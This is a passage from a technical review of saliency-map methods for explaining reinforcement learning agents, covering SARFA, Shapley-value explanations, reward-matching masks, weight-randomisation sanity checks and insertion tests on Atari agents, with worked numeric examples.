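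An advantage map also depends on whether one takes the gradient before or after the subtraction. For two actions, the advantage branch could output 5s + b and 5s − b, where s comes from the score display and b from the ball. The subtraction would remove the shared 5s, so it would not affect the Q-values or the agent's play, and training would not push the network to remove it. But a gradient map of the branch's raw output would give the score display 5 and the ball 1. Wang and colleagues describe their maps as gradients of the branches, so some of the brightness in their advantage maps could come from a shared term like this. Their map for the open road was nearly dark, which suggests that the shared term was small at least in that frame.

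An ordinary Q-network can also provide both maps. The researcher averages its Q-values to get the value map, and subtracts that average from each Q-value to get the advantage map.

Greydanus and colleagues found that their action maps and value maps marked very different regions. In Breakout, their trained agent's action map marked the ball and the paddle, while its value map marked the upper left corner of the screen, where the agent dug a tunnel through the bricks. In one game, the value map was fairly inactive at first, but 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". But the value map shows only that the agent's estimate of future points had come to depend on this part of the wall. A network could learn that dependence without learning to aim the ball there.

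The Space Invaders maps come closer to showing that the agent aims. An alien became bright on the action map first, then on the value map as the shot and its reward approached.

Even an action map of this kind can include changes that don't affect the choice, such as an equal rise in all the logits. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* also gives the all-actions formula as the reason the maps changed little when random numbers replaced the output layer's weights.

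### SARFA

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), a score that focuses on the chosen action. It works with any way of hiding a feature. They blurred patches of the screen in Atari games and removed one piece at a time in chess and Go.

The motivating example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but the older formulas mark it as important because removing it changes the value of every move by roughly the same amount. The older formulas that compare all actions also mark a certain black pawn, because removing it makes another move more attractive, even though the value of the bishop move doesn't change.

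SARFA first turns the Q-values into numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(a) = e^Q(a) / (sum of e^Q over all actions)

Specificity is the drop in this number for the chosen action when a feature is hidden:

Δp = P(chosen) before − P(chosen) after

If hiding White's queen changes all the Q-values equally, Δp is 0. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax to the others, before and after the change. It measures how far apart the two results are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ:

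D = sum over the other actions of P′(a) × ln[P′(a) / P(a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

In this formula, P and P′ are the softmax values of the other actions before and after hiding the feature. K is 1 if their relative standing has not changed and approaches 0 as it changes more. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the ball-and-score game, P(left) is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88. Blanking the score display changes the Q-values from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, which leaves P(left) at 0.88. So Δp is 0, and the display's saliency is 0. Blanking the ball makes both Q-values 2, so P(left) falls to 0.5 and Δp is 0.38. There is only one other action, so D is 0 and K is 1. The ball's saliency is therefore 2 × 0.38 / 1.38, or about 0.55.

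Anyone implementing SARFA should take K from the original paper. The appendix of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* prints K as the divergence itself, probably by mistake. With that formula, the ball would score 0.

K can be a weak filter. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 3, 1 and 1, and hiding a feature raises one of the 1s to 3. As with the black pawn, the chosen action's own Q-value stays the same, but P(chosen) falls from 0.79 to 0.47 because another action now has an equal Q-value. D is 0.33 and K is 0.75, which gives a score of 0.45. With no penalty (K = 1), the score would be 0.48. D can become larger when there are dozens of legal moves, as in chess, and the penalty then has more effect.

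SARFA scores also depend on the units of the reward. Dividing every Q-value in the ball-and-score game by 50 would not change any of the agent's moves, but it would shrink the gap between the actions to 0.04, the same as in Seaquest. The ball's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.02. SARFA scores are therefore safer to compare within one map than between games.

### How well did SARFA do in its own tests?

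Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. Players saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Squared change (Greydanus's method) | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Drop in Q-value (Iyer's method) | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

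SARFA did best on both measures, but the paper reports the study inconsistently. The text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as slightly better than no map, but in the table players do far worse with them. The introduction claims improvements of nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time over existing approaches, and neither figure matches the table. I would not rely on the reported size of the effect.

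Even a reliable result would only show that the maps helped people find the right move. A map that marks the pieces involved in a correct move is a useful hint, whether or not the program relied on those pieces.

For a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning it ranked a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time. Neither Δp nor K did as well alone, and the harmonic mean beat other ways of combining them. Its AUC was still 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random unimportant piece from each position. But as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* objects, this test measures agreement with human reasoning, so the result is evidence that the maps are plausible.

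For Go and Atari, the paper gives example pictures but no measurements. In one Go position, the squared-change map marked almost every stone on the board, while SARFA marked a group of four white stones and the black stones around it. SARFA's highlights were also smaller and more focused in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, but that doesn't show they were correct. Later insertion tests, which provide better evidence, favoured SARFA for explaining advantages, and occlusion and RISE for explaining state values.

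Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA cannot mark an absence, such as an empty file that a chess move depends on, because it only removes features. It also removes them one at a time, so it misses combinations of features.

### A feature can decide the action and earn nothing

Explaining an action doesn't show whether a feature helps the agent do well. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. Both routes are equally short, so the sign determines the action but contributes nothing to the agent's performance.

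A feature's Shapley value is the average change in an output when that feature becomes known, taken over all combinations of the other features. In one small grid world, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and the best move is always north. The predicted return for going north is 8 in the two squares farther from the goal and 9 in the two nearer ones. For an agent in a farther square, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, so the coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. Knowing the coordinate changes the prediction but not the action, since the agent would go north and get a return of 8 without it.

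A map that explains the value can also miss the features that determine the action. In tic-tac-toe, an optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is always 0 and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, including the two squares with the opposing marks that force the player to block.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour (how it acts), its outcome (the return it can expect) and its prediction (its estimate of that return). A value map explains a prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) warns that explaining predictions does not reveal how features shape behaviour or outcomes.

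### Should the map explain the reward?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most saliency methods are wrong to look for the features that preserve the policy's action, a principle they call action matching. Agents train to earn reward, and different actions can earn the same reward. For example, a car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 both avoid a collision. A map that has to account for the exact angle may mark details that don't affect safety.

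They also imagine two agents that both move right, one to catch a ball in the middle and the other to avoid a ball on the left. They claim that action matching would give both the same map, but this doesn't follow. Hiding the left ball could change the second agent's action without changing the first's, so a method that tests each network could tell them apart.

Their remedy is to train a mask network, much as Shi and colleagues did, but to compare rewards instead of actions. For an observation s and a mask m, the mask network receives

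−[R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(m × s))]²

where π is the policy and R is the reward for its action. They kept the penalty on the mask's total brightness. The game provides no gradient from reward back to action, so the mask network learns by reinforcement learning, and the game resets after each step. An extended version compares the rewards over several steps. With ten steps, the masks in Duckietown covered the same lane lines but farther ahead.

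Yang and colleagues first let policies play on masked images alone. In Enduro, the average return was 2,802 with reward matching, 2,755 with the action-matching masks of Shi and colleagues, 1,741 with local blur maps and 820 with gradient maps. In Space Invaders, it was 740 with action matching and 738 with reward matching. These near ties give little reason to prefer reward matching.

In the more informative Duckietown experiments, action matching marked the left white, middle yellow and right white lines, while reward matching usually marked only the right one. Yang and colleagues then removed each line from the road. The policy's reward was about the same without the yellow line, slightly lower without the left line, and far lower without the right line. Action-matching masks trained by reinforcement learning still marked the yellow line, so it was marked because of the choice of target,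 not the training method.

The yellow line is therefore unnecessary for the reward, but the policy may still respond to it. Masked and unmasked driving produced more similar actions when the road had yellow lines. Yang and colleagues call this a kind of overfitting to the actions, but if the map is meant to explain the actions, it is a reason to mark the line.

They also retrained the policy on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still marked the line. They took this as further proof that the line was irrelevant, since the policy had learned without it. But a network can react to something it never saw in training, and if it does, a faithful map of its actions should mark that thing.

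Reward matching has practical limits too. Only 1.36% of steps in Pong and 4.37% in Breakout bring a nonzero reward. On most other steps, almost any action earns 0, so even a blank mask can match the reward. Comparing several steps reduces this problem. The method also needs a known reward and a way to return to the same situation, which may not be available for a robot in a kitchen. Yang and colleagues concede that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and suggest using both methods.

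### Choosing the output

The right output depends on the question. The table gives the drop in each output when someone blanks one feature of the ball-and-score game.

| Question | Output to explain | Score display | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why left and not right? | Q(left) − Q(right) | 0 | 2 |
| Why left and not the average action? | Q(left) minus the average Q-value | 0 | 1 |
| What makes left the more probable choice? | Softmax probability of left | 0 | 0.38 |
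| How good is the situation on average? | Average Q-value | 2 | 0 |
| What return does the network expect from left? | Q(left) | 2 | 1 |

With more than two actions (Atari games have up to 18), comparing the chosen action with the runner-up is often clearer than comparing it with the average, because a feature can raise the chosen action's advantage just by lowering the estimated value of an action the policy would never take.

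None of these outputs can show whether the agent needs a feature to earn its reward. To test this, a researcher has to hide or remove the feature and let the agent keep playing, because its later actions may change too.

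## Does the map change when the learned weights are replaced by random ones?

One can test a saliency map for any output by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers failed it.

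### How the test works

The weight randomisation test starts from a trained network and its saliency map for some image. The tester replaces only the output layer's weights with random numbers and computes a new map of the same image. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and repeats this until no learned weights remain, computing a new map each time. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. It took 17 steps on Inception v3, a large network that labels photographs. They also randomised single layers while keeping all the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

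If a saliency map stays the same when random weights replace all the learned ones, it can reflect only the image and the network's architecture, so it cannot show what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using three measures. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels by score. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the averages, spread and joint variation of scores in small windows. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record the direction and strength of the edges in each map. On all three, identical maps score 1 and unrelated noise scores about 0.

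When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the plain gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map did not, however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, so the correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero. They count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, although its SSIM values stayed about as high as those of guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomisation.

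### Why a random network can draw a sensible picture

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. It outlines the bird in a photograph of one, and a viewer who expects a classifier to rely on the bird may take that outline as an explanation.

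"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains the resemblance with a very small network. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds up the outputs. Nine units cover each interior pixel, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a uniform area the nine units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge only some are active, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

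Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness can also reproduce the image because the product is zero wherever the image is black, whatever the weights. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers in place of gradients, and the structure of the input still dominated the result, especially in sparse images such as white digits on black. Many Atari screens are similarly sparse. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would leave the empty part of a Breakout screen dark and could light up the ball, the paddle and the bricks, even if the network had never been trained.

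### Training on shuffled labels

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the method and architecture the same but shuffled the labels of all the training images, then trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. If a method produces similar maps for such a network and for one trained on the true labels, the maps cannot explain the real relationship between images and labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

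For a policy trained by imitation, the counterpart of training on shuffled labels is to shuffle the expert's actions among the recorded observations and train the network to memorise them. Using random rewards in reinforcement learning tests something else. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and the game never ends. With γ = 0.99, every action in every situation then has an expected return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. A well-trained network would always output 50, and a faithful map of it would be blank. In a real game of Breakout, the rewards stop when the last ball drops past the paddle, so the ball's position would still affect the expected return and a faithful map could still mark it. Recording a set of frames and training a network to memorise a random Q-value for each would be closer to shuffling labels.

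Whether the second agent is trained on shuffled actions or random rewards, the tester has to compute both agents' maps on the same frames, because a badly trained agent reaches different parts of the game from a good one. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes the test as extremely time-consuming even for classifiers, since networks need long training and special settings to fit random labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both the weight and the label randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in images. None of the Atari studies below tried shuffled actions or random rewards, and at most they randomised weights.

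### Five perturbation methods on four Atari games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André applied the weight test to agents trained on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs) that used Mnih and colleagues' design of three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. For 1,000 states of each game, the researchers randomised the network's weights from the output layer towards the input and compared each new map with the original. The maps came from occlusion, SARFA, RISE, LIME and the local blur of Greydanus and colleagues.

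They used the same three similarity measures and first checked them on pairs of random maps, which scored between about 0.01 and 0.04. A random layer can invert a map, so that bright areas turn dark and dark areas bright. To avoid counting this as a real change, they compared the original with both the new map and its inverse and kept the higher similarity.

Occlusion, SARFA and RISE passed this check. Their maps depended on the learned weights about as strongly as the maps from the best gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested on classifiers. Huber, Limmer and André did not tune the methods to do well on the check, because it is only meant to identify methods that do not work at all.

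LIME passed on rank correlation and SSIM, but its maps for the trained and random networks were very similar on the HOG measure. The likely cause is that LIME's superpixels depend only on the frame, so their borders stay in place while the scores change, and the HOG measure picks up those borders. This is a poor reason to reject LIME, but it affects how a LIME map should be read. The policy determines how bright a patch is, but the segmentation algorithm determines its outline, so a neat outline around a ghost is not evidence that the policy recognises ghosts.

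### The output layer and the all-actions formula

The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues barely changed when the output layer's weights were randomized, a serious weakness because that layer turns the network's internal activations into a preference for one action over another. Huber, Limmer and André tried two fixes. Covering the spots with black instead of blurring them made little difference. The second fix changed the formula, which originally added up the squared changes in all the outputs. Using occlusion's formula for the chosen action instead made the maps depend far more on the weights.

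A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and W the weights of the output layer. The outputs then change by WΔh, and the score is ½‖WΔh‖². If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are m actions, the average score is

½ × m × σ² × ‖Δh‖²

The size of Δh depends only on the layers below the output layer, which are still trained. If blurring the ball changes the hidden layer by 3 units and blurring a brick changes it by 1, a random output layer will on average make the ball nine times as bright as the brick. With 18 actions, individual scores typically differ from their average by about a third, which is rarely enough to reverse the order. If the trained output layer also responds roughly in proportion to the size of the hidden change, the maps from the trained and random output layers will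 look alike.

With the chosen-action formula, the score is the drop in a single output. When the weights are random, this drop is as likely to be negative as positive, so the ball can be the brightest or the darkest part of the map.

Huber, Limmer and André's repair restricted the score to one action and replaced a squared change with a signed one. They fault the original formula for taking all the actions into account, and regard their result as the first computational evidence for the same criticism by Puri and colleagues. But some of the improvement may come from keeping the sign. If the score were the squared change in the chosen action's output alone, its average under random weights would still be proportional to ‖Δh‖², although the score would vary more. Testing this score would separate the two effects.

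Work on classifiers supports making the score specific to one output. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the possible labels compete for each pixel, which makes the product of gradient and input much more sensitive to randomised weights. Relevance propagation still showed a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the same change removed most of it.

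### Relevance propagation on Pac-Man

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested the selective form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance to the single largest contributor in each convolutional layer. In their 2020 preprint, they describe applying cascading randomisation to a Pac-Man agent over a stream of 1,000 states. The maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those of the fully connected layers. The researchers concluded that the maps do not discriminate between actions, so a map for "left" may look much like a map for "right".

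In the fully connected layers, their method divides relevance in proportion to each unit's positive contribution, which is its activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 10 and 1. With equal positive weights, the first receives 10/11 of the relevance. With random weights, the second would receive more only if its weight were more than ten times the first unit's, so the activations largely determine the result.

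This limitation matters because researchers still use relevance propagation for agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the αβ rule, in some cases with α = 1 and β = 0, a setting that also counts only positive contributions. Its networks and rules for the other layers may differ from those of the Pac-Man study, so they need their own test. Until they are tested, it would be safer to use such maps to study what influences the network in general than to explain why it preferred one action.

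### Is guided backpropagation only an edge detector in games?

Rosynski and colleagues dispute that the finding of Adebayo and colleagues applies to game-playing agents. They say that guided backpropagation visualises the learned model in deep reinforcement learning and does more than detect edges. But they did not run the randomisation test, and argue instead from example frames and their experience of debugging.

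Most of the frames cannot show whether a map depends on the learned weights. A Breakout ball covers only a few pixels on a black background, so a map of its edges looks almost the same as a map of the ball. The closest comparison to a randomisation test used a Seaquest network saved after 325 training episodes, when about 75% of its actions had been random. Its guided backpropagation maps already had some gradients around the fish and other features. Rosynski and colleagues took this as a sign of early learning, but an edge-like response that needs no learning would look much the same, and they show no map from before training began.

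Other examples are better evidence that the maps depend on the learned weights. One Seaquest agent had learned to stay at a fixed depth and shoot sideways. The map of its state value strongly marked fish at that depth and left fish elsewhere almost dark. An edge detector would have marked all the fish, because they all have edges. In another agent, the value and advantage branches gave different maps for the same frame, and the value map put more weight on the divers already collected. An edge detector has no branches, so it would give only one map. These are a few selected frames, but they are hard to explain if the maps don't depend on the weights at all.

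Saliency maps have also helped find bugs other than the two errors in the value branch of a Seaquest agent. In a recurrent agent whose output gradients were zero, a layer-by-layer check showed that only the first three layers were learning. After the faulty bidirectional layers were replaced, the higher layers began to learn as well.

Adebayo and colleagues argue that a method which is insensitive to the weights cannot help with debugging, so the two papers seem to conflict, but they may concern different kinds of fault. A badly connected or untrained layer can make gradients vanish or behave erratically, and any method that passes gradients through that layer can reveal the fault. Discovering that a working policy relies on the wrong object requires a map that shows what the policy learned, and the debugging cases do not test whether the maps do so. Cascading randomisation of the agents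 in those cases would have tested this much more directly, without retraining.

### The result depends on the images

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) give a better reason to doubt the verdict on guided backpropagation. In a standard image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing for a saliency map to mark. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network should respond to it because the digit determines the label. Both maps can be right, in which case their similarity doesn't show whether the method works.

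They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to respond to a feature that a random network would not be expected to favour. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. On the same picture, guided backpropagation marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. The maps for a network trained to about 77% accuracy marked the relevant photograph, while a random network's map marked both.

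Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failures may be artefacts of the images, and that the test may be too weak to rank the methods. Their evidence is also a small set of example maps, but they used images with a known right answer, which the Atari frames of Rosynski and colleagues lack.

Games with fixed backgrounds resemble the plain digit pictures. On a Breakout screen, a random network and a good policy both have little to respond to except the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. Large blank areas also inflate the similarity measures. For a window in two maps A and B, SSIM is

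[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average score in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are zero throughout the window, the formula gives 1. Suppose 80% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest have nothing in common. The average SSIM is then about 0.8, although everything visible in the map has changed. Huber, Weitz and colleagues give shared zeros as the reason for the relatively high SSIM values in their Pac-Man test.

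Rank correlation can be even more misleading. If 80% of the pixels score zero in both maps and the others have positive scores in unrelated orders, the Spearman correlation is 0.98. Signed scores largely avoid this problem because the blank pixels fall in the middle of the ranking instead of at the bottom. The pairs of random maps that Huber, Limmer and André used to check their measures had no shared blank areas, so a similarity of about 0.01 is too strict a standard for unrelated maps of a game. Comparing maps from two networks with different random weights on the same frames would give a fairer standard.

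A fixed background therefore makes it easier for a sound method to fail the test, but gives less reason to doubt a pass. The low similarities for occlusion, SARFA and RISE are more convincing because a fixed background tends to raise similarity. A pass does not show that the map marks the right object. To test that in Pong, one could follow Yona and Greenfeld and train two networks on the same frames, one to move towards the ball's height and the other towards the enemy paddle's, then check whether the bright area moves from one object to the other.

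### A bigger change does not make a better map

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows why ranking methods by how much their maps change is unreliable. Pure noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, which makes the second factor of the SSIM formula very small. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy, which probably explains part of their good performance.

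In Binder and colleagues' comparison on image classifiers, guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods under weight randomisation. When they instead replaced parts of the image with blurred versions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly outperformed the same three methods. Tests that alter the image have their own problems, but this reversal is a good reason not to choose a method by its randomisation score.

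Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it either, trained or random, so the grass should be dark on the maps from before and after randomisation. This argument no longer applies once the layer that reads the pixels is also randomised, as it was in the Atari tests.

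Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, cause a related problem. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, and found that its scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should therefore have stayed similar, since the network still computed much the same thing. The DQNs in the Atari studies have no skip connections, but the transformer networks in many recent robot policies do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer that classifies images, and randomising all its blocks changed the maps greatly. For a robot policy of this kind, the tester should record how much the predicted actions change at each step of the randomisation, because an unchanged map counts against the method only if the policy's output has changed.

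## Does changing the highlighted pixels change the action?

Changing the marked pixels and measuring the effect on the output is a more direct check than randomising the weights. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko based two tests, deletion and insertion, on this idea when they introduced RISE for image classifiers in 2018.

### How the tests work

The insertion test needs a frame, its saliency map, one output of the policy and a fill, such as black, to cover the hidden pixels. It has five steps:

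1. Sort the pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest.
2. Cover the whole frame with the fill and record the output.
3. Restore the next batch of pixels in the sorted order, run the policy again and record the output.
4. Repeat step 3 until the frame is complete.
5. Plot the output against the share of pixels restored, and take the area under the curve.

A large area means that the output recovered early, which counts in the map's favour. The deletion test starts from the intact frame and covers the highest-ranked pixels first, so there a small area is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the insertion score as an average:

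insertion score = average of f(x_S) over the restored sets S

Here f is the output, and x_S is the frame with the pixels in S restored and the rest still covered. In the original version, insertion starts from a blurred image, while deletion sets pixels to zero.

Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so a washed-out RISE map that is hard to read can still score well if it ranks them well.

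Two saliency maps can get the same score on the insertion test but different scores on the deletion test. For example, the Pac-Man policy that outputs 1 if at least one of two ghosts is visible might receive a frame containing only the ghosts and a wall. One map ranks a ghost first, the wall second and the other ghost last, while another map ranks both ghosts above the wall. In the insertion test, restoring one ghost brings the output back to 1, so both maps score 0.83. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the output falls to 0 only when both ghosts are gone, so the first map scores 0.83 and the second scores 0.5.

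### The tester also has to choose an output

In the ball-and-score game, Q(left) is 2s + b and the advantage of left is b, where s stands for the score display and b for the ball. With each feature as one batch, the insertion test gives these results:

| Output recorded | Restored first | Output after 0, 1 and 2 features | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | Score display | 0, 2, 3 | 1.75 |
| Q(left) | Ball | 0, 1, 3 | 1.25 |
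| Advantage of left | Score display | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of left | Ball | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

In an insertion test, a map that ranks the score display first scores well if the tester records the Q-value but poorly if the tester records the advantage. An insertion score therefore means little unless the test records the output that the map should explain.

### Insertion scores on four Atari games

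Huber, Limmer and André therefore recorded both outputs when they ran the insertion test on their four Atari agents. They used 1,000 frames from each game and restored 84 of the 7,056 pixels at each step, about 1.2% of the frame. They covered the hidden pixels with black in one version and with random brightness values in another. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so blacking out an object more or less deletes it. As a baseline, they scored random saliency maps.

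Q-values in Pac-Man ranged from about 1 to 50, so each was divided by the Q-value of the intact frame. The advantages were not rescaled. The table shows the best method in each version of the test, with the results for random maps in brackets. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across frames.

| Game | Q-value, black fill | Advantage, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, random fill |
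|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 ± 3.2 (0.53 ± 0.8) | SARFA 1.70 ± 0.8 (0.06 ± 0.3) | RISE 1.10 ± 2.0 (0.85 ± 1.5) | RISE −0.01 ± 1.1 (−0.22 ± 1.0) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 ± 9.6 (2.13 ± 3.1) | LIME 0.71 ± 1.4 (0.07 ± 0.2) | LIME −0.48 ± 4.1 (−2.21 ± 2.9) | RISE 0.85 ± 6.1 (−0.76 ± 5.8) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 ± 3.1 (0.51 ± 0.4) | SARFA 1.22 ± 0.9 (0.16 ± 0.2) | RISE 0.92 ± 1.1 (0.88 ± 1.1) | Local blur 0.38 ± 1.2 (0.40 ± 1.2) |
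| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 ± 0.3 (0.56 ± 0.1) | SARFA 0.59 ± 0.4 (0.13 ± 0.2) | RISE −0.39 ± 0.4 (−1.10 ± 0.8) | LIME 0.87 ± 3.6 (0.89 ± 4.2) |

When the highlighted pixels were filled with black, the best saliency maps clearly beat random maps. SARFA had the highest advantage score in three games, and occlusion did very well on Q-values. With random fill, most of the lead disappeared. Random maps beat every method on the advantage score in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

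The spreads are large, often larger than the averages. If the 1,000 frames were independent, a standard deviation of 3.2 would leave an uncertainty of only about 0.1 in the average, so occlusion's lead in Pac-Man is not due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because frames from the same stretch of play resemble each other, but probably not by enough to matter here. In Space Invaders, the best methods did about as well as random maps, and the gap between 0.87 and 0.89 is far too small to show that they did worse. For someone reading one map of one frame, the spread matters more than the average, because a method with a good average can still fail on that frame.

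Some scores are surprisingly high. Every Q-value curve ends at 1 because the values are divided by the real frame's Q-value, and the size of the scores implies that the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Occlusion's score of 3.08 therefore means that the partly restored frames had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the real frame.

Features that lower the Q-value could explain part of this. Suppose a network gives a covered frame a Q-value of 4, a visible fruit adds 2 and a visible ghost subtracts 3, so the intact frame is worth 3. Restoring the fruit first gives Q-values of 4, 6 and 3, and the area under that curve, divided by the intact frame's value, is 1.58. Restoring the ghost first gives 4, 1 and 3, and the same calculation gives 0.75. A map that ranks the ghost first therefore gets the lower score, even though the ghost changes the Q-value more.

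The insertion test gives higher scores to maps that rank features by how much they raise the output. Occlusion keeps the sign of each change and ranks the ghost last, while the local blur method of Greydanus and colleagues squares the changes and ranks the ghost first. This ranking may have contributed to the blur method's weak Q-value scores with black fill, such as 0.66 in Pac-Man and 0.58 in Frostbite, but the fill colour probably mattered more.

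### Methods do well when their fill matches the test's

Huber, Limmer and André had chosen the settings of each method by its insertion scores, averaged over both fills. The best affordable settings for occlusion and SARFA used black. They then repeated the test with grey squares for occlusion and blurred spots for SARFA. These are the Pac-Man results:

| Map | Output recorded | Black-fill test | Random-fill test |
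|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the fill moved the same formula, applied to the same agent, from far above the random maps to below them, or the reverse. Black occlusion measures how the Q-value changes when part of the frame turns black, and the black-fill test measures nearly the same thing. Grey probably suits the random-fill test because random brightness values average out to a middle grey, so a filter that sums over many pixels responds similarly to both. Blur's success in the random-fill test is harder to explain. Blur was meant to make maps less dependent on a choice of colour, and Huber, Limmer and André were surprised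 that it did not.

An insertion test can miss a mistake in an occlusion map when both use the same fill colour. Suppose a Breakout policy reacts to a gap in the brick wall. The gap is black, so covering it with black changes nothing, and a black occlusion map gives it a score of 0. A black-fill insertion test starts from a black image, where the gap's pixels already have their true colour, so ranking them last doesn't lower the map's test score. With grey squares, the gap would get a nonzero score, and a grey-fill test would score the map higher for it.

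Huber, Limmer and André conclude that such maps show only how sensitive the agent is to a particular kind of change, and that researchers must decide which changes are meaningful for their application. In practice, this means testing a map with at least one fill that its method did not use.

### How does a policy respond to a half-blank frame?

When hiding some pixels changes a policy's output, the policy may have lost information that it uses in play, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar image itself. Atrey and colleagues describe this off-distribution problem in causal terms. The state of a game normally determines its pixels, but a saliency method changes some of them directly, so the resulting image may not correspond to any state the game can reach.

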